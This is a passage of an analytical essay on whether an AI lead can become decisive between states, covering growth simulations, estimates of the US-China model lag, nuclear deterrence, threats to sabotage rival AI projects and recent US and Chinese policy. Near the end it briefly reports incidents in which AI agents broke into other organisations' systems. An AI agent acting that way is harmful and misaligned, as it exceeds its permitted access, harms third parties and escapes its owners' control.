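In the right-hand column, a chip shortage can hurt the follower even if it limits how much AI the leader can use, because the richer country can afford more of the scarce chips.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. The gaps closed in only about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer than the follower. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed.

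| What drove the 100-fold gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology lead feeding itself (*a* above zero) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Technology and deployment reinforcing each other | 2 | Less than 1% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. With his other ranges, the gaps can never close when *a* is positive, so his choice of range for *a* largely determined the finding that leads usually widen. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which *a* was not positive, only 82 produced a 100-fold gap. Across all the runs in which the gap widened less dramatically, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

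Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from an estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this progress mattered for the broader technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals had copied what they could. He chose these fractions for simplicity, although there is some evidence for the first. If rivals copied nearly all of the speed-up, *a* could remain negative even with fully automated research.

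He also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap once the leader was five times richer. Under one set of policies, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Under the other, ecosystem containment, it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

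| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided when the technology lead feeds itself | 100-fold gap avoided in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps. When the technology lead is self-reinforcing, strong denial that starts while the gap is still small prevents a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time. But even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06 in the model, and *a* can be as high as 0.50, so denial was bound to fail in many of these runs. The column with the more favorable results is based on only about 80 runs.

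In Sytsma's model the follower restricts the leader, but in reality the United States leads and restricts China. China can retaliate in some ways, such as by limiting exports of the rare earths it refines, but it can't deny American companies advanced chips. The results therefore show more about what it would take to stop a leader than about what China could do.

The simulations also assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country can keep adding AI workers without running into tasks that only people can do. When Sytsma drops this assumption, a lead in deployment adds less to income while people still do most of the work, but the results approach those of the main model as AI takes over. He concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing of a decisive advantage without necessarily preventing it. He also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under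 control, which removes one of the main ways the leading country could harm itself.

The model's parameters also stay fixed for 20 years. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If copying sped up as the gap grew, the lead would level off at some large but finite size. Sytsma acknowledges this and presents his results as conditional, not as forecasts.

### How far behind the followers are

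The best available evidence on copying is how long other developers take to match the best models. According to Epoch AI, American companies have made every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had found the previous October.

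These figures are less precise than they look. The four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points on the index. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress at the average pace. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how such differences arise. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. An analyst can compare the follower with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth trends to both countries' scores, and each method gives a different number of months.

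Estimates of the gap in test scores vary even more. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. That estimate used the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%.

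The difference arises partly because Anthropic had released a newer model by November and partly because the tests differ. When the best models answer most questions correctly, a test can no longer separate them well, so a small gap in scores can hide several months of progress. Estimates of the gap in months are more informative here, and they mostly agree. Inc. Russia reports that in April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and found it cheaper to use than a small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

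Followers catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This requires only access to the better model, which American companies sell. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. The method helps a follower stay close to the leader but is much less useful for overtaking it, because the follower's model learns what the leader's model can already do.

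Stealing a model's weights would immediately give the thief that model's capabilities, but the model would soon be out of date. Without the knowledge and compute to train the next one, the thief would fall behind again. Aschenbrenner worried about an exception, a stolen model that could do AI research and so might supply much of that knowledge.

In autumn 2026 the US government and American companies made copying harder. The Department of Commerce restricted the chips Chinese companies could rent abroad, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says that Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. These measures are a small version of the effort Davidson thought a leader would need to make. A nine-month lag would be above the average since 2023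 but well within the range, so the measures haven't yet produced a lead of a new kind.

Sytsma's model gives a steady lag, like the estimated one of around seven months, when *a* is negative but the leader keeps adding to its lead from some other source, such as more compute or talent. The gap settles at the size where copying removes as much as the leader adds. If a technology lead were already strongly reinforcing itself, the lag should be getting longer, and there is little sign of that. But AI contributed little to AI research for most of the period these estimates cover, so they can't rule out that *a* will change once AI contributes more.

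### What seven months would be worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast technology is changing. If AI spreads like electricity, a seven-month lead in models will matter very little, because companies and armies will take decades to adapt. If a century of progress fits into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, a seven-month lead is worth about six years of progress at the earlier pace. Forethought estimates that the number of AI researchers companies could run might multiply by 25 each year. This implies that a developer seven months ahead would have about six and a half times as many as its rival, even if both were on the same path. Chinese developers are not on the same path, because they have far less compute.

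Faster progress could also make copying faster. A follower seven months behind would have its own AI systems that could do research, and it could use them to work out how the leader's latest model was built. Past catch-up depended on human engineers, so it is poor evidence of how quickly AI could copy a model. Davidson was more uncertain about this than about any other part of his argument.

Comparisons of models also leave out much of what decides a contest between states. They cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers may keep more capable ones for their own research. They measure what one copy of a model can do, but a country that can run millions of copies gets far more from it than one that can run a few thousand. A follower with an equally good model but much less compute could therefore have no technology gap and still face Sytsma's deployment gap.

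None of this establishes how many months of lead would make the leader safe or the follower's position hopeless. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from American policies that they wanted the largest lead possible. The lead needed depends on what the leader intends to do with the time.

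A short lead could become permanent if the leader used it to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as taking control of most of the energy in space, cutting them off from advanced chips for good, or destroying their ability to fight back. Each would require a deliberate decision by a government or whoever controlled the AI. Rivals would probably see at least some of the preparations and might act before they were complete.

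## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Destroying a rival's ability to fight back would be the hardest way to make a lead in AI permanent, because the most important rivals have nuclear weapons. A losing rival could still threaten the leader's cities, however rich the leader became. Nuclear weapons are also the clearest case of a technology that people say changed the nature of power, so those who expect the same of AI often start with this comparison.

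### What nuclear weapons changed

Scholars call the change that nuclear weapons brought to war the nuclear revolution. It came partly from the size of the explosions but also, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s, from a nuclear-armed state's ability to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its armed forces.

Extra warheads add little security once both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Suppose that 50 of a country's warheads would survive any attack, and that losing 50 cities would be worse for the attacker than anything it could win. Attacking then makes no sense. Another thousand warheads wouldn't help the attacker unless they could destroy nearly all of the 50 survivors, and the defender would gain little by having 500 survivors instead. Both sides can stop well short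 of superiority and still be safe from conquest. The situation in which each side can retaliate this way is called mutual assured destruction.

The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to explain the consequences in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. In earlier times it would have needed a great-power ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Its nuclear forces now make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States, despite its advantage in warheads, tanks and money, has not even persuaded it to stop developing them.

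Fearon compares conflict between major powers before 1945 to wrestling, where size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one even if he cares less about the match. Nuclear crises are more like auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more may outbid a stronger one. War remains possible, and the danger grows when both sides care intensely, as they might over Taiwan.

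Through earlier changes in technology, a much stronger state could still usually conquer a weaker one that stood alone. Nuclear weapons ended that, but they changed less in other contests, such as the American war in Vietnam.

Some scholars doubt that the change is permanent. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they still thought so seventeen years later. The superpowers' behaviour in the Cold War also fits the theory poorly. Each built tens of thousands of warheads and kept looking for ways to destroy the other's arsenal, which is odd if extra weapons add so little.

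### Feature by feature

AI differs from nuclear weapons in most of the features that made the nuclear revolution possible.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | A test explosion, which other countries can detect | None: abilities rise gradually, and definitions of AGI differ |
| Demonstrable effect | One bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima | Test scores and commercial use; nobody has seen superintelligence in a war |
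| Ceiling on useful quantity | Low, once enough weapons would survive an attack | None known: more compute runs more copies |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian use | Reactors and medicine, which inspectors can tell apart from weapons | The same model can serve a hospital and an army |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium | Copying a model costs almost nothing, though running it takes chips |

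The most important difference is that the usefulness of nuclear weapons has a ceiling. A poor country with a few dozen well-hidden warheads can deter a rich one without matching its arsenal. It isn't clear that any fixed amount of AI would protect a weak state in the same way. If more copies of a model always help, neither the leader nor the follower ever has enough. There may be ceilings for particular tasks, since a country that has repaired every flaw in its software has less use for more models that look for flaws. But nobody has shown that such a ceiling exists for national power as a whole.

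The lack of a threshold or a demonstration makes it harder for leaders to judge the danger. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like but know much less about what life would be like if another state won the race to AGI. A government that can't picture the danger might take too little or too much risk to prevent it.

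Private ownership and civilian use complicate any agreement to control AI. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few visible facilities, but inspectors of AI would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware or marking them with verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. The proposal would be less demanding for states than a ban, but it would still require a way to catch anyone who copies a military model onto ordinary chips.

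### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Leopold Aschenbrenner claims in Situational Awareness that a lead in superintelligence would probably allow a state to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. If he is right, AI would reverse the nuclear revolution, and a large enough lead could once again allow one great power to conquer another.

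Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined such claims in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight.

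Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface, and by steering fleets of underwater drones. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles, some of it in waters where the rival can sabotage sensors. It can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine from a decoy. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic.

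Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it could not have been confident of destroying them all.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers, the large trucks that Russia and China drive between hiding places. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and there are plenty of photographs to train a model on. Finding launchers faster would reduce the area that an attacker must bomb. But the defender has inexpensive countermeasures that don't require good AI, such as netting over roads, fake launchers and faster trucks.

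A rough calculation shows how demanding a splendid first strike is. Suppose the defender has 12 submarines and 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 112 is 0.99^112, or about 32%. To be 90% confident, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each target. In practice, the chances wouldn't be fully independent. One excellent sensor might find every submarine, which makes complete success more likely than the calculation implies, but one unnoticed countermeasure might also fool that sensor everywhere.

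Missile defence could in principle stop the surviving missiles. It would have to track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish real warheads from decoys that cost far less than interceptors, and hit the warheads within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could sort decoys from warheads faster, but only if its training data resemble the decoys an enemy would use, and enemies have a strong incentive to disguise theirs.

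Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon points out that states have failed to keep out huge volumes of illegal drugs, so they might also fail to keep out small nuclear devices. He also reports a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal.

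Attacks on command systems are harder to judge because AI is already improving quickly at hacking. The American command system has more than 150 parts, from satellites to radars, and some of them surely have flaws. But disabling communications would only give an attacker time to destroy the weapons. Some countries have planned for losing their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was dead. An attacker also couldn't test its hacking tools on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

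The case that deterrence will survive is therefore strong if defenders have time to respond. Its critics attack that condition in two ways.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. But if AI did most of the leading state's design and engineering, its interceptors might cost $100,000 each while the lagging state still paid $1 million for each missile. The leading state could also afford radar satellites over every ocean, laser satellites that detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and drones to follow them. The paper adds that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens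 of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be more willing to order one.

His numbers support a weaker conclusion. His example needs the cost of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts savings of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring interceptor and missile to the same price. In the accounts he gives for two small rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending, so removing both entirely would cut costs only two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from production, where he thinks expensive components could become much cheaper because most of their price is design and testing. That may be true, but a country would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors, and a rival would see it doing so.

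Speed is the more serious challenge, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge. They describe a race between one state turning AI progress into a military advantage and the threatened state adapting. If AI went from below human level to far above it within months, the defender might not have time to build more decoys. The defender might not even see the breakthrough, because its rival could locate the launchers by running a better model on years of stored satellite data. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armed forces to take much longer than such a breakthrough would to test the capability and trust it with a decision this serious. Lalwani says a president who hears that an AI system has located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty may reasonably doubt it.

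How certain a first strike must be of success is a political question. Many scholars think a strike that destroys 90% of an arsenal is useless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long been to limit damage as much as possible, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI raised the expected success of a first strike from 70% to 95%, these scholars would see little difference, but Beijing might find an American threat more believable.

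AI can also make the world more dangerous even if it doesn't make a successful first strike possible. A state that fears an attack could destroy its weapons may build more of them, drive its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each step protects its ability to retaliate but raises the risk of an accident.

If Fearon is right that deterrence will hold, the benefits of winning the AI race are smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks, at least against nuclear powers. AI could still help a state take marginal territory, and it could help small groups make biological weapons, which worries Fearon more.

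### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects AI to break nuclear deterrence has reason to stop its rival's AI project while it still can. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base their theory of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on this idea (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025). They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that no state will make such a bid because each expects this.

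A state could begin by secretly spoiling a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other, to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to allow inspections. They argue that a state can't reliably protect its project, since missiles can reach any large building and hackers or insiders can get into a buried one.

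The analogy with mutual assured destruction is loose. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to punish a state for using weapons it already has, whereas MAIM relies on threats to prevent a state from acquiring a capability, so it more closely resembles past attacks on nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of the German programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. These cases are weak evidence that sabotage works. North Korea built the bomb anyway, Iran went on enriching uranium after the cyberattacks, and Germany was far from a bomb in any case. Such attacks can delay a programme, however, which may be valuable if a few months decide the race.

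MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Much of it is visible, because frontier training needs enormous data centres, scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But rivals can't tell from a building's power consumption what its machines are working on, or whether researchers inside have found a much more efficient method. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Spies could find out some of this, but if American laboratories improved their security, their rivals would know less and might assume the worst.

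States must also be able to do enough damage. A missile can destroy a data centre, but the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere and other sites to work from. Because most of the world's compute is in the United States, China would have many more targets to hit than the United States would. Covert sabotage won't deter a rival government if engineers mistake it for a bug. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance and defences could also make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. States would then have only missile threats left, which would be dangerously unstable.

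The hardest condition to meet is agreement on where the line lies. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but there is no clear point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. The clearest candidate is AI research done without people, which might lead to recursive self-improvement, but developers are handing research to AI gradually. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code while people choose the direction. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether people were still choosing it, and would find it even harder to decide what share of automated research would justify a strike on a nuclear power.

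*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, also finds the red lines too unclear for effective deterrence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that states would struggle to prove who had attacked them and might be unable to retaliate.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone plans for them, and that governments can at least steer that impulse toward something more stable. This is a good reason to expect sabotage and prepare for it. But peace would still depend on whether rivals can see each other's progress, can reach each other's projects, and agree on which line must not be crossed. The first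 and third conditions are mostly missing.

MAIM also depends on the premise that Fearon rejects. A state would risk war with a nuclear power to stop that power's AI project only if it thought losing the race would leave it defenceless. If its own nuclear weapons will keep protecting it, it can safely wait.

### Racing, ambiguity and preventive attack

Most contributors to the Perry World House volume accept that the approach to AGI is dangerous but disagree about why. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from ambiguity. She starts from what political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another because neither can tell defence from preparation for attack. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long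 period in which AGI is near but nobody knows how near could be similar. Kreps therefore favours moving quickly, provided governments can observe each other's progress. She also hopes AGI itself will help by simulating crises and warning leaders how the other side may react.

Miles Brundage thinks the AI race is the danger. In his paper, he points out that developers used to test models for many months before release and now often give outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of three leading companies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. He fears that armed forces will behave the same way, and that automated systems could escalate a clash before anyone could stop it.

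Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she sees a long ambiguous period that faster progress could shorten. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period is already short, and faster progress would mostly reduce the time for precautions.

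The Cold War supports Kreps's argument about ambiguity more than her argument about speed. American fears about the number of Soviet missiles eased in 1961, when satellite photographs showed how few there were. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both. Better information and communication made the rivalry safer, and neither came from building weapons faster. Kreps admits that states have an incentive to hide their progress while others reveal theirs, and a race strengthens that incentive. Her argument is really for openness, which would be just as necessary in a slower race.

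Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, asks how such tension could lead to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Its targets could include laboratories, chip factories, power plants or researchers. In his account, what leaders believe matters more than what AI can do. A government that thinks its rival is about to achieve a splendid first strike may attack even if such a strike is impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks that countries take with AI in their nuclear forces.

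According to Mueller, a state can protect its AI projects from attack with defences, spare sites and hidden facilities, but it must pay for these in advance, and they may slow its own research. Cyberattacks cost so little that a rival may try one even when success is unlikely. A state can also threaten to retaliate, which works best against an obvious missile strike and badly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Threatening only the attacker's AI industry may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly lose its own weaker industry to destroy the leader's stronger one.

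The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or being open about progress. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders saw the alternative as slow defeat. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI for good might reason similarly. But they might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to use them better, in which case wrecking the American projects would harm China too. Beijing may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

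Other RAND papers propose ways to make an attack less tempting without relying on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes making the American AI industry hard to cripple. Resilience has an advantage over MAIM in a crisis, because a state that can survive an attack on its data centres has less reason to strike first. It would also undermine MAIM, which depends on data centres being easy to hit.

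Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that governments should be careful about what they say. An official who announces that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest may be trying to win funding at home, but foreign leaders will hear it too, and some may conclude that waiting is too dangerous.

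## How governments describe the stakes

American officials often talk about AI as a race that one country will win, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn against. Their policies are less consistent than their speeches. Washington and Beijing both act on more than one of the three claims about AI, and a policy's name is often a poor guide to which claim it relies on.

### Washington

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. President Trump wrote in the introduction, quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, that breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". He also called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance.

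Steamships also reshaped the balance of power, so this is not yet a claim that AI is new in kind. Most of the plan's measures treat AI as a strategic resource. The administration wanted to speed up permits for data centres, close gaps in the chip controls, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they wouldn't buy Chinese ones. But officials come close to Ding's view when they argue that slow adoption by large, established organisations, in health care for example, is a bigger obstacle than any lack of good models. A few other measures, such as testing frontier models for national security risks, fit the new-in-kind claim better.

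Officials compared the contest to the space race, but competition over AI adoption or chips has no finish line as the space race did. The comparison works only if the first country to reach self-improving AI stays ahead permanently, and few of the plan's measures depend on that assumption.

Pax Silica relies much more plainly on the strategic resource claim. The State Department launched this coalition in December 2025, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain, to secure the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Officials said that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, and that the twenty-first runs on compute and the minerals that feed it. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, this is the dependency logic. It applies to the United States as well as its rivals, because China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium.

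In 2026 the administration changed its vocabulary after Trump, who disliked the term "artificial intelligence", proposed renaming the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's "super intelligence" therefore includes chatbots and drone software, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. Washington has mostly renamed AI, but a reader who confuses the two terms could conclude that it has officially adopted the claim that AI is something new in kind.

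One document using the new name does rely on part of that claim, namely that a company can own an AI system and still fail to control it. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

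The older language of leadership has survived alongside the new name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet, lists as achievements the removal of the previous administration's AI policies and an order to protect companies from inconsistent state laws. In November, Trump used the race to answer voters of both parties who had objected to the unchecked building of data centres. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said another country would build them if the United States didn't, and that he would not let American companies build them abroad. Taken literally, the second statement would make it harder to follow the Action Plan's recommendation to sell American AI to allies.

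### Beijing

In its 2017 national plan, the Chinese government called AI a strategic technology and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 comes much closer to describing AI as a general-purpose technology. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, asked officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan's targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

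Such targets make adoption a political priority, as Ding's theory recommends, but they are also the kind of central direction he expects to work badly. Their effect will depend heavily on what officials count as use. A province can reach 70% by counting every new phone with an AI assistant, even if its factories haven't changed how they work.

The emphasis on adoption also suits a country with few advanced chips, since it directs attention to a contest China can win without the best models. Beijing still treats AI as a strategic resource, however. It delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmakers, and it has used export restrictions on gallium and germanium as bargaining tools.

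It is harder to tell whether Beijing also accepts the new-in-kind claim and is trying to build AGI first. A CNAS report by Stokes considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and finds a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim of the Chinese AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be.

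This finding matters for American policy because the case for racing usually assumes a rival who is racing for the same thing. If China mainly wants wide adoption, an American government that puts everything into reaching AGI first may be neglecting the competition over adoption. But leaders of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have said AGI is their goal, and a government that directs private effort as closely as Segal describes could adopt that goal quickly.

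### AI sovereignty

Governments that expect to win neither contest talk more about AI sovereignty. Clancy and Naugle define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, including data, skilled workers, infrastructure and the training and running of models. They propose measuring it by the share of a country's computing capacity that comes from its own sources and the share of its frontier models that does.

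A country can become more sovereign by this measure while losing power. Suppose it uses ten units of computing capacity, two in its own data centres and eight rented from American companies. Its sovereignty score is 20%. If it stops renting, the score rises to 100% and the country is safer from a foreign cut-off, but it is otherwise much weaker because it has only a fifth of its former capacity.

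Clancy and Naugle compare rented computing capacity to a borrowed aircraft carrier, which a country can lose if it quarrels with the lender. They compare chips installed at home to fighters bought abroad, which still leave the country dependent on the seller for the next generation. Machines at home are also targets, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres.

The main objection to AI sovereignty is its cost. Segal doubts that it is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers, let alone for developing economies. In 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. Private investors in the United States put roughly half that total into AI in 2024 alone. Even the richest countries cannot be fully independent, because no country makes all the chips and the machines that print them.

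The objection is strongest against building frontier models. A tax office can run an open-weight model on its own machines at a modest cost, and nobody abroad can switch it off. That protects essential government services, but the country still depends on others for newer models and the chips to run them.

Washington offers other countries a version of sovereignty based on buying American technology. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), officials promised allies "sovereign AI technologies", and Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". By Clancy and Naugle's measure, imported data centres are sovereign only if the buyer can keep them running without the seller. The Commerce Department has rewritten its chip rules several times in two years, so buyers may doubt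 that they could do this.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Putting AI under the trade officials gave the talks an existing channel and senior leadership, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt discussions about AI accidents.

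At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement didn't use it.

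Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The White House accord is voluntary, so Washington might not hear about an American company's accident in time to warn anyone.

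The talks did little to limit the rivalry that autumn. On November 10, Bessent said the next meeting would cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

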